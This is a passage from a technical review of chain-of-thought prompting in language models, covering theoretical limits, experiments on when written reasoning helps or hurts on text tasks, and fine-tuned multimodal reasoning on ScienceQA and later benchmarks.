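| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best; Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where this helps |
| About $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking the cups |
| A polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ | With all polynomial lengths allowed, exactly $\mathsf{P}$, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

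With about $n^2$ steps, for example, a transformer can work out whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets. The positive results assume a slight change to the standard layer design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a layer reads earlier tokens. The claim that a model can't do the same work without steps depends on conjectures such as $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$.

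These theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that a prompt will use them. Feng and colleagues tested whether training finds them by giving small transformers a million examples of each of four tasks, including arithmetic and equations. Three-layer models trained on written steps were nearly perfect, even on systems of five equations, where the chain runs to about 500 tokens. Models trained on answers alone mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with up to five layers.

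The theorems also apply to inputs that grow without limit, whereas GSM8K problems are short. The large models of 2022 had dozens of layers, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to be the whole reason PaLM solved so few of these problems without writing out steps.

### Facts that seldom appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, offer an explanation based on the training data. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly to an oceanic climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two links that it has seen many times. In symbols, if $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$, then

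$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_{B} P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

and a model may know both terms on the right well without having learned the one on the left.

To test this, they built artificial worlds of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, with random links showing which variables directly influenced others. They trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples from each world. Each sample included only a cluster of neighbouring variables, and 25 pairs that were strongly related but not directly linked never appeared together. The model then had to estimate the probability of one variable in such a pair given the other, either immediately or after generating values for other variables.

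Generating intermediate variables made the estimates more accurate, and the model did about as well when it chose the variables itself as when Prystawski and colleagues supplied the ideal ones. Irrelevant variables didn't help. Steps also didn't help much when each sample included nearly all the variables, or when the clusters grouped variables that had little influence on each other. For related pairs that had appeared together in training, direct estimates were already almost perfect.

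Each stepwise estimate averaged ten generated chains. With only a few chains, the error was high because the sampled values varied widely, so the steps did not improve every individual estimate. This is consistent with the gains from voting over many chains in word problems. The experiment applies more naturally to a bare instruction to think step by step than to worked examples, since the model saw no worked reasoning in its prompt.

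The two explanations cover different failures. The question about France needs only two steps, so depth is hardly the obstacle. A model trained on every possible swap of two cups could still be unable to track a long shuffle without writing anything down.

### Wrong exemplars and scrambled chains

If a model benefits from the reasoning in the written steps, exemplars with bad reasoning should hurt its performance. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) wrote such exemplars for GSM8K in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one finds that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the same answer.

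They tested a version of GPT-3 on 800 problems:

| Exemplars in the prompt | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
| Steps in scrambled order | 23.1% |
| Steps unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

Exemplars with invalid reasoning still produced almost three quarters of the gain. Yet when the model reached the right answer, its steps were nearly always sound, so it wasn't copying the exemplars' logic. The exemplars seem mainly to have shown it what a solution looks like, with steps that use the numbers in the question and follow one another, while the ability to reason came from earlier training. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* found something similar for later models, and in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023), invalid exemplars barely changed the scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

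This is compatible with the 2022 ablations, which changed what the model wrote before answering, for example by limiting it to an equation. Wang and colleagues instead changed the reasoning in the prompt, and the model still wrote useful steps.

The order of the steps matters much less once a chain is complete. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had one model write reasoning for multiple-choice questions, then gave that text to a model that only had to pick the answer. On 1,500 questions, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning and 84.2% with it. Shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy only to 83.5%, and shuffling every word lowered it to 69.6%. Removing sentences that stated the answer made little difference, while encyclopedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit. A finished chain contains the intermediate results, so a model reading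 it can pick them out in any order, whereas the model writing it can draw only on earlier steps.

### Dots that do work

Li and colleagues' theory explains why writing a row of dots didn't help LaMDA in 2022. When a model writes out an intermediate result, that result goes back into its first layer for further computation. Dots can't pass on a result this way because they are the same whatever the model has computed. They do still give the model extra positions where it can compute in parallel, and a model can learn to use them.

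Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that dots can help a 34-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch. The model had to decide whether a list of short digit strings contained three whose digits, added position by position, gave a sum ending in zero at every position. On lists of 12 strings, it scored 66% without dots, close to guessing, and 100% with them. The task suits dots because the model can process pairs of strings in parallel. Each dot can handle one pair, and a later layer can look for a third string that completes the sum.

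To learn this, the model had to train on a mixture of dots and written chains that listed the pair sums independently. Training on dots alone left it at about 71% on slightly longer lists, and chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it to use dots. Even with a polynomial number of dots, a transformer stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so dots shouldn't let it solve the cups problem.

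Some much larger models now benefit from dots without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 chains of small equations, such as x = 51 and y = 2x − 21, followed by a question about y. Adding meaningless filler between the question and the answer raised accuracy from 31% to 61%. The accuracy of Kimi K2, another open model, rose from 18% to 36%. The 2022 result therefore held for the models of that time but does not extend to language models in general.

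Brauer and colleagues also decoded intermediate values from DeepSeek V3's internal states. With dots, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered directly, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots seem to give the model more room for its ordinary single pass, while writing out the steps lets it work through them one after another.

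### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A model could write sensible steps without using them to get its answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested this on lookup problems with invented names, in which the model follows two to six links from one name to another. They changed one fact, recorded the model's internal activity as it wrote the altered step, and inserted that activity at the same point in the original run. If the model uses the step, the final answer should change to the name that the altered step leads to.

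For Qwen3-4B, it did so in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the activity at a random place. Editing the written step, an easier and more common test, gave 88.2%, so that test probably overstates the dependence somewhat. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share fell from 68% on two-link problems to 30% on six-link ones. The tasks were artificial, and the tests used only runs in which the model had answered correctly.

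Reasoning models often settle on an answer long before they stop writing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains off after each sentence and made the model answer. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, after 43–68% of the chain in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and after only 13–23% in a Gemma model. On competition mathematics, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs when the researchers changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it, even though the later sentences often seemed to recheck the work. The study included only chains that had improved on the direct answer, so it doesn't show how often a chain has no effect.

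### Evidence that is not in words

For photographs and recordings, the serial account supports the expectation from the 2022 experiments that writing out steps helps with calculations that follow perception, such as tracking a series of moves on a board. The locality account suggests that steps also help when a familiar intermediate fact connects the picture to the answer. For example, a model asked about the climate where a photograph was taken might do better if it first names the landmark, then the city.

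Prystawski and colleagues point out that reasoning brings in no new data from the world. *MIRL* (2026) applies a related idea to models that describe an image and then reason from the description. If $I$ is the image, $q$ the question, $\mathcal{D}$ the description and $a$ the answer, then

$$I(a; I \mid q) \le I(\mathcal{D}; I \mid q)$$

where $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$ measures how much information two things share. The answer can reflect no more of the image than the description preserved. This holds strictly only if the model reasons from the description alone. Most vision-language models can still draw on the encoded image while they write, so a chain may help them use a detail that a direct answer would have missed.

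The image encoding sets a firmer limit, because written steps can't restore visual details that the encoding leaves out. Gao, Huang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that encoders trained to match images with text tend to keep what is easy to put into words, such as a cat on a table, and lose details such as whether two line segments cross. If two drawings differ only in that crossing and the encoder turns both into the same numbers, a model asked whether the segments cross is equally likely to answer "yes" to each, whatever steps it writes, so its expected accuracy over the pair can't exceed 50%.

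## Which text tasks gain and which lose

If a written step helps mainly by carrying a result forward, chains of thought should help most on tasks with intermediate results. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To CoT or not to CoT?* by collecting other researchers' published results and then running 14 models on 20 datasets.

### The published comparisons

"To CoT or not to CoT?" searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. It found 110 that tested the same model on the same dataset with and without a chain-of-thought prompt, which gave 1,218 comparisons. It left out models that take images, models fine-tuned to write chains, and methods that combine several chains, so the results cover prompting on text.

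Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking coin flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, including translation, reading comprehension and common sense, the average score was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues don't count this 0.7-point gain as a success, because writing out a chain takes more computation and direct answering might gain as much from the same amount, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

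Several of the largest gains outside those three categories came from tasks that involve some hidden calculation. One navigation task is classed as spatial reasoning but essentially requires counting steps. A test of moral judgement combines two separate questions, so the model has to answer both and then find the option that matches both answers. A few gains don't fit this explanation, such as those on tasks where a model has to state how confident it is.

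Published results may also overstate the gains from chain-of-thought prompting, since researchers have more reason to report a prompt that worked. The new tests are therefore stronger evidence than the published results.

### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

These are the average scores without exemplars, in percent:

| Type of task | Example | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
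| Mathematics | GSM8K | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | Deductions from stated rules | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | Exam questions | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | Murder mysteries | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Common sense | CommonsenseQA | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

The mathematics figure is probably too low. It includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which all 14 models scored between 18% and 28% in both conditions. Guessing among four options would score about the same, so GPQA was unlikely to show a gain. Without it, the average gain in mathematics would be about 37 points.

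Results on soft reasoning vary widely between models, which the average doesn't show. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o rose from 65.9% to 74.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 67.6% to 75.7%, while the much smaller Qwen 2 7B fell from 54.4% to 49.4%. A strong model can benefit from written steps on a problem told entirely in prose. On the murder mysteries, where the model has to work out which suspect had the motive, means and opportunity, GPT-4o went from 70.8% to 87.6%.

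Sprague and colleagues call the mysteries "semi-symbolic" because a rule about motive, means and opportunity underlies each story. They gave the same label to MuSiQue, a set of questions that each link several facts, and found no overall gain there. Without a case like this, the label could make their thesis hard to refute, because almost any multi-step task looks partly symbolic once it has shown a gain.

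Across the knowledge, soft-reasoning and common-sense datasets, the gains were statistically significant in 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset. Of those 59, 26 were on two broad exam sets, MMLU and MMLU Pro. The threshold for significance was strict, so the test may have missed some small but real gains.

### The equals sign

MMLU covers subjects from elementary mathematics to medical genetics. To find out which of its questions gained from chain-of-thought prompting, Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions and chains of thought. They found that the equals sign was a useful predictor, and that the full classifier predicted gains no better than that sign alone. They then divided the questions by whether "=" appeared in the question or the model's response.

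Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's overall MMLU score by 4.2 points. The 10% of questions with an equals sign contributed 2.4 of those points, which means scores rose by about 23 points on those questions and 2 on the rest. On MMLU Pro, a harder set with much more mathematics, questions with an equals sign contributed 17.1 of the 17.7 points GPT-4o gained.

The pattern varies between models. Those questions accounted for 94% of Llama 3.1 70B's gain on MMLU but only 10% of Llama 2 7B's. The sign is also of limited use for deciding in advance whether to ask for a chain of thought, because it sometimes appears only in the response.

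### Setting up a problem and working it out

In one word problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, but Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. To find the true number, a model first has to work out that 48 is 1.2 times the answer, then divide 48 by 1.2 to get 40. Sprague and colleagues called these stages planning and execution, and asked which of them chain-of-thought prompting improves.

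They had models write the plan as a short Python program, or as formal statements for logic problems. The model then either answered immediately or worked through the plan in writing. In a third version, ordinary software did the execution: a Python interpreter for mathematics and a theorem prover for logic. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent:

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K with larger numbers | Logical deduction |
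|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 |
| Plan, then software | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 |

Having a plan added only about 3 points, and most of the gain came from working through it. An equation-only prompt had similarly done little for LaMDA on GSM8K in 2022. Software carried out the plan more reliably when the numbers were large or the deductions strict, and Sprague and colleagues describe chain of thought as "a poor (but universal) approximation to such solvers".

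The software had no advantage on ordinary GSM8K, where the arithmetic is easy. On FOLIO, another set of logic problems, it scored 70.0%, compared with 72.4% for chain-of-thought prompting, partly because one in six of the model's formal plans failed to run. A solver is better only if the model can correctly translate the problem into a formal language, and many everyday questions have no suitable formal language.

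### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

Average gains near zero can hide tasks on which chain-of-thought prompting seriously hurts performance. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such tasks in psychology, where experiments have shown that people sometimes do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. They picked six kinds of task and expected that, for three of them, whatever made thinking harmful to people would also affect a model.

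Chain-of-thought prompting can lower accuracy on artificial grammar learning, a task in which participants see strings of letters generated by hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. People also do worse at this task when they explain their reasoning, apparently because the pattern is statistical and explaining leads them to settle on a definite rule. In one comparison, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering directly and 62.5% with chain-of-thought prompting. A more elaborate method that explores several lines of reasoning reached 64.6%.

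The study's best-known figure also comes from this task. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 36.3 points lower than GPT-4o did when answering directly. Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, since these are different models. The 31 points that GPT-4o itself lost with chain-of-thought prompting are better evidence.

Another task used images. The model saw a face and had to find the same person among five candidates. People who describe a face in words become worse at recognising it, and Liu and colleagues expected the same of models, because words are too coarse to capture what distinguishes one face from another. Accuracy was lower with a chain in all six models:

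| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2% | 6.0% |

The two InternVL2 models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, often because they answered that all the pictures showed the same person, so their losses provide little evidence about face recognition. The drop in the other four models is consistent with a chain steering the answer towards features that are easy to name. People recognise a face largely by how its features are arranged, but they tend to describe the features one at a time, and many faces fit the same description. Researchers have found other such losses on perception tasks with images.

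The remaining task of this kind was learning labels with exceptions. The model guessed which of two labels each of ten vehicles had and received feedback, then repeated the list until it got every label right or had made 15 passes. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time. Each vehicle also had its own colour, and earlier feedback stayed in the prompt, so the model could find a vehicle's label by looking up its colour there.

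GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly and 12.5 when it wrote a chain of thought before each guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 to 6.4 and Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5. With chains, GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about eight vehicles in ten, which is what the 80% rule gives on its own. The model seems to have kept returning to the rule in its reasoning, although it had already been given the correct labels.

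### Where the human parallel failed

In the other three tasks, thinking worsens people's performance, but Liu and colleagues saw reasons why it might not worsen a model's. The models' results were mixed.

When people try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true, they become worse at noticing the contradiction. Models were given a similar task, judging whether pairs such as "If A then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B" could both be true. On one set of sentences, chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2%, which is close to chance, to 93.9%. Its accuracy had little room to fall, and the task needs the kind of logic that chain-of-thought helps with. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best score without chain-of-thought, 73.2%, and fell to 68.2% with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that chain-of-thought can do harm only where a model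 already answers reasonably well without it.

A second image task showed two cups of different sizes, one containing water, and asked how much water the other would need for the water in both to reach the rim at the same angle of tilt. People do better when they imagine tilting the cups than when they reason in words, but a vision-language model has no experience of handling cups. Scores ranged from 31% to 42% across models and conditions, and none of the differences were statistically significant. With only 100 problems, though, the test could easily have missed a change of several percentage points.

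The last task was choosing the best of four apartments from a list of their features. People who saw 48 statements for one second each chose better after a distraction than after deliberating, since they couldn't remember enough to deliberate well. The models had all 320 statements in the prompt and could add up the good and bad points. With chain-of-thought prompting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 50% to 62% when the best two apartments were close and from 81% to 95% when the winner was clear. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 42% to 6% on the close choices, mainly because it often gave no answer after its chain of thought.

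Liu and colleagues later compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague's tests and found that theirs included more and larger losses. Psychology is therefore a useful guide to where chain-of-thought prompting may do harm, but because Liu and colleagues were looking for losses, their results can't show how common losses are. They acknowledge that adapting the last three tasks for models may have removed the effect seen in people.

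### What the instruction was worth in 2025

Many newer models write out steps without being asked, so telling them to "Think step by step" adds less. Meincke and colleagues measured the instruction's remaining effect on questions from GPQA, where the models in Sprague's study had scored near chance.

Compared with an instruction to answer directly, chain-of-thought prompting raised the average score of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5% and of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7%. GPT-4o-mini gained 4.4%, which was not statistically significant. But most of these models also answered less consistently. Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 attempts. On that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1% but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2%. The two measures can differ because one wrong answer in 25 attempts hardly affects the average but excludes the question from the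 count. Chain-of-thought prompting could therefore make a model worse for a user who needs the same correct answer every time.

Among reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9% and o4-mini 3.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. The instruction made replies from these models take 20–80% longer, typically 10 to 20 seconds. Replies from ordinary models took 35–600% longer.

Even when telling a model to reason step by step adds little, preventing it from writing steps can greatly reduce its accuracy, as it did for the small models that Kurtulush tested on GSM8K.

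### Current models with reasoning switched off

Many recent models are hybrids, with a thinking mode that users can turn off while the weights stay the same. In mathematics, turning it off often replaces a long chain of thought with a shorter one, so the difference in scores between the two modes understates what the chain contributes. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B kept reconsidering its work in its visible replies even with thinking off. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, those replies were 2.7 times as long as those of an older model with no thinking mode, whose own replies were far too long to be bare answers. Asking a reasoning model for a direct answer isn't a reliable way to get one either, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

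*Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises a benchmark in which extra reasoning generally helped with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. In 72 of the benchmark's domains, many of which involve simple factual questions, it made little difference or lowered scores. These results broadly resemble the pattern Sprague and colleagues found.

Recent papers also report gains on some tasks that don't involve equations. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on GoEmotions, where the model chooses among fine-grained emotion labels. On simpler sentiment tasks, such as judging product reviews, it lowered scores in 36–57% of comparisons. *BrainBench* (2026) reports gains on questions about what someone means in a social situation, where further reasoning can correct an overly literal first reading. Thinking hurt on some trick questions about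 everyday physics, because the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

Thinking can also make models read more literally. If someone says that some of the guests have left, listeners usually assume that others are still there, although the sentence would also be true if everyone had gone. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) finds that thinking pushes models towards the strictly logical meaning of "some" and "or". The prompts were identical apart from an empty thinking block, which makes the comparison unusually clean. Whether the change counts as a loss depends on the task, because the literal reading is correct in a logic exercise and often wrong in conversation.

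On other tasks, thinking makes no difference because it doesn't address what the model is missing. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether models treat a source differently when its statistics are impossible. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B barely distinguished such sources from ones with valid statistics, whether thinking was on or off. *SyntaxBench* (2026) covers puzzles about the letters in a string. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with or without thinking on four tasks it had almost mastered, while Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognising palindromes with thinking on.

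A loss can also come from how a model reasons, and a different procedure may then reduce it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions about what other people believe or intend. Longer reasoning was associated with more failures, perhaps partly because harder questions prompt longer chains. But the models also tended to start from the options and look for a way to justify one. They were less easily misled by the wrong options when they had to work out an answer before matching it to an option.

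## Science questions with pictures: the first test beyond text

The first sizeable test of written reasoning about pictures was ScienceQA, a set of 21,208 multiple-choice school science questions introduced in *Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022). Nearly half the questions (10,332) come with a picture, usually a diagram. About nine in ten of all the questions have a written explanation of the answer, so a model can train on the reasoning as well as the answers.

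The questions cover natural science, social science and language, from first grade to the end of high school. One asks whether a baby's hand opens a cabinet door with a push or a pull. A lecture gives general background, in this case the definition of a force and its two directions. The explanation then applies that background to the question, reasoning that the force on the door is a pull because it points towards the baby's hand. Lectures average 125 words and explanations 48.

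The language models Lu and colleagues used couldn't take images as input, so a captioning program described each picture in a sentence or so. The models therefore worked entirely in text, even though the task included pictures.

### Explanations after the answer

Lu and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with two exemplars, and fine-tuned UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 223 million parameters. Adding lectures and explanations gave small gains on the 4,241 test questions:

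| Model | Answer only | Answer, then lecture and explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, prompted | 73.97% | 75.17% | 1.20 |
| UnifiedQA, fine-tuned | 70.12% | 74.11% | 3.99 |

Lu and colleagues count the explanations as a chain of thought, but both models wrote them after the answer, so they couldn't change it. UnifiedQA's gain must come from training on the explanations. GPT-3's gain, if it isn't chance, can come only from the explanations in its exemplars. On questions with pictures, GPT-3's accuracy barely changed, from 67.28% to 67.43%, while UnifiedQA's rose from 61.38% to 66.53%.

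On a sample of 1,000 questions, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 55.4% when it wrote the lecture and explanation before the answer instead of after it. Lu and colleagues attribute this mainly to replies that stopped early or hit the length limit before giving an answer. Length can't be the whole reason, though, because GPT-3 scored about the same when it wrote only the short explanation first (56.0%) and somewhat better when it wrote only the much longer lecture first (60.6%).

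They also tried an oracle condition, in which the model receives a correct intermediate step instead of having to produce it. With the correct lecture and explanation in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 94.13%, 18.96 points above its best ordinary result. Nearly all of the gain came from the explanation. GPT-3 scored 94.03% with the explanation alone and 73.59% with the lecture alone, so it evidently didn't lack general background.

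Better reasoning could add at most these 18.96 points, and probably fewer. An explanation in ScienceQA typically states the relevant fact from the picture, draws the inference and ends with the conclusion. A model given such an explanation may only have to match its last sentence to an answer option.

### Why writing the reasoning first failed

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, looked more closely at the fall in accuracy. They fine-tuned a language model of about 200 million parameters on ScienceQA, at first without any information from the pictures. It scored 81.63% when trained to give only the answer, and 69.32% when trained to write a rationale (the reasoning) and then the answer. This time the length limit did not cause the drop, because the outputs always stayed below 400 tokens and the limit was 512.

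Zhang and colleagues concluded that faulty rationales were misleading the model, but their results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. A version that gave the answer before the rationale scored 69.68%, almost as low, even though a rationale can't mislead the model about an answer it has already given. Learning to produce both in one output seems to have been enough to lower the small model's score. UnifiedQA had gained from the same order, so this effect may depend on the model or the training.

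They next split the job between two models with the same design. The first reads the question, any accompanying text and the options, and writes a rationale. The second reads all of that plus the rationale, and gives the answer. They trained the two separately, and the second learned from the correct rationales supplied with ScienceQA. In the test, it had to rely on the first model's rationales.

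Splitting the task raised accuracy to 78.57%, which recovered most of the loss but left it 3 points below the accuracy of direct answers. Zhang and colleagues read 50 of the system's errors and found that 56% involved invented visual details.

### The magnets

One question shows two magnets and asks whether they will attract or repel each other. The accompanying text explains that magnets pull together when they attract and push apart when they repel, but only the picture shows which poles are facing.

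In the correct rationale, a north pole faces a south pole, and different poles attract, so the magnets attract. The model without the picture produced a rationale in which two south poles were closest, and like poles repel, so the magnets would repel. Its physics and reasoning were correct, but it had made up which poles were closest.

The wrong rationale differs from the correct one in only a few words. This helps explain how the first model's rationales could score 90.73 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a text's wording matches a reference, and still lower the system's accuracy. ScienceQA has only 261 different lectures, and many of its questions repeat. A model can therefore learn the usual wording of a magnet problem from the training set, but it needs the picture to tell which way the magnets face in a new problem.

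### Captions and image features

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of supplying the missing facts. Adding a caption to the input of both models raised accuracy from 78.57% to 79.37%. Giving both models numerical features computed from the image, instead of a caption, raised it to 85.31%.

To compute the features, the image encoder divides the picture into patches and produces a list of numbers for each, which a learned conversion brings to the length of the lists the language model uses for words. Let $H_{\text{text}}$ hold one row for each text token and $H_{\text{image}}$ one row for each patch. Each token then gathers information from the patches through attention:

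$$H_{\text{attn}} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{H_{\text{text}}\, H_{\text{image}}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) H_{\text{image}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a row. The product inside the brackets measures how well each token matches each patch, and the softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. Each token then receives its own weighted average of the patches. For example, the average for the token "pole" could come mainly from patches that show the ends of the magnets.

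A gate then decides how much of this to mix into the text:

$$\lambda = \text{sigmoid}(W_l H_{\text{text}} + W_v H_{\text{attn}})$$

$$H_{\text{fuse}} = (1 - \lambda)\, H_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, H_{\text{attn}}$$

The model learns the weights $W_l$ and $W_v$ during training. Every value in $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The model keeps the original text representation where the value is near 0 and replaces it with the image information where the value is near 1. It then writes its rationale or answer from the mixture, $H_{\text{fuse}}$. For questions without a picture, the image rows are all zeros.

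With the features, the system corrected 17 of the 28 errors (60.7%) that involved invented details, including the one about the magnets. Detail within the picture seems to matter, because the score was only 82.86% when a different encoder supplied a single summary of the whole image, repeated for every position.

The poor result for captions fits the limit discussed earlier, that reasoning from a description can't use what the description leaves out. A caption such as "two bar magnets side by side" would be accurate but wouldn't help answer this question. But the test is weak evidence about captions in general. Zhang and colleagues point out that later multimodal models write much more detailed captions, and a caption written to help answer the question could name the poles.

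### What the reasoning itself added

The rise from 78.57% to 85.31% measures the value of the image features, since the system wrote a rationale in both cases. To find the effect of the rationale, the comparison has to hold the image information fixed:

| Method | Text only | With image features |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 81.63% | 82.62% |
| Rationale first, with two models | 78.57% | 85.31% |
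| Effect of the rationale | −3.06 | +2.69 |

Writing a rationale helped when the model had the picture and hurt without it. Adding image features raised the score by 6.74 points for the system that wrote a rationale, but by only 0.99 for the one that answered directly. This is probably because a rationale has to state the visual fact the answer depends on, so training on rationales shows the model what to look for, while training on answers alone gives it only a single letter to learn from.

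For a larger version with 738 million parameters, the two-model design raised the score by 5.89 points, from 84.56% to 90.45%. Both comparisons are imperfect because the two-model system has twice as many weights and is trained on written explanations that the direct-answer model is not trained on.

Zhang and colleagues got comparable results when they replaced the human-written explanations with ones generated by existing models. They used ChatGPT for questions without pictures and InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, for questions with pictures.

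### Final scores and remaining errors

The larger system scored 90.45% on ScienceQA, compared with 88.40% for crowd workers, 86.54% for a system that combined GPT-4 with other tools, and 83.99% for GPT-4 working from captions. Its lead over GPT-4, a much bigger model, is less surprising given that it had trained on more than 12,000 ScienceQA questions, while GPT-4 had seen two in its prompt.

Results were much weaker on A-OKVQA, a set of 25,000 questions about images that require general knowledge. The smaller system scored 50.57%, against 47.86% for a language-only baseline and 49.1% for ViLBERT, an earlier model that takes images and text.

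Zhang and colleagues also sorted 50 of their system's remaining errors on ScienceQA. They classed 80% as failures of common sense, 14% as contradictions in the reasoning, and 6% as wrong answers despite a correct or empty rationale. The common-sense group includes misread maps and miscounted objects, which are at least partly failures of perception. This suggests that getting facts out of the picture remained a large part of the problem even when the system had image features.

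### How much the early results established

These experiments barely tested chain-of-thought prompting on images. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned small models rather than prompting them, because this let them adapt the design to take in image features. Lu and colleagues prompted a large model, but used captions instead of pictures, and their successful version gave its answer before the reasoning. The two studies did establish that the weak point of such systems was extracting the visual facts. GPT-3 did very well when it received the right explanation, and the smaller models wrote sound arguments from false observations.

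A larger model gained less from reasoning first. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on ScienceQA with the reasoning either before or after the answer. LLaVA scored 90.92% with the reasoning first and 89.77% with the answer first. Putting the reasoning first mainly sped up training, since the model reached 89.77% in half as many passes through the data. Both versions learned from the same explanations, so this comparison isolates the effect of order better than Zhang's does.

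ScienceQA is also a weak test of vision. Half of its questions have no picture, and *Visual Instruction Tuning* notes that some of the others can be answered without theirs. Zhang's text-only model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Researchers later checked other benchmarks for the same weakness by replacing the images with blank ones.

### ScienceQA today

Current models have almost no room left to improve on ScienceQA. *From Stages to States* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested several without fine-tuning them for the benchmark. Kimi-K3 scored 98.33%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 98.30%, Claude Opus 5 98.16% and GPT-5.6 Sol 97.88%. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 19 of the 4,241 questions. The questions have been public since 2022, so some models may have trained on them.

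Much smaller models had reached this level by 2025. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) reports 98.07% on ScienceQA and 87.42% on A-OKVQA for InternVL2.5-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. Including correct rationales in the exemplars changed the model's ScienceQA score by less than half a point.

Yu and colleagues also applied Zhang's two-model method to three recent vision-language models and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, in which a single model learns to write the answer and then the reasoning. M³CoT is a harder set of 11,289 questions on science, common sense and mathematics. Each cell gives accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, then with Zhang's method.

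| Model | ScienceQA | M³CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.11 → 95.68 | 79.42 → 76.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.89 → 96.53 | 81.62 → 78.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.59 → 95.50 | 84.73 → 75.93 |

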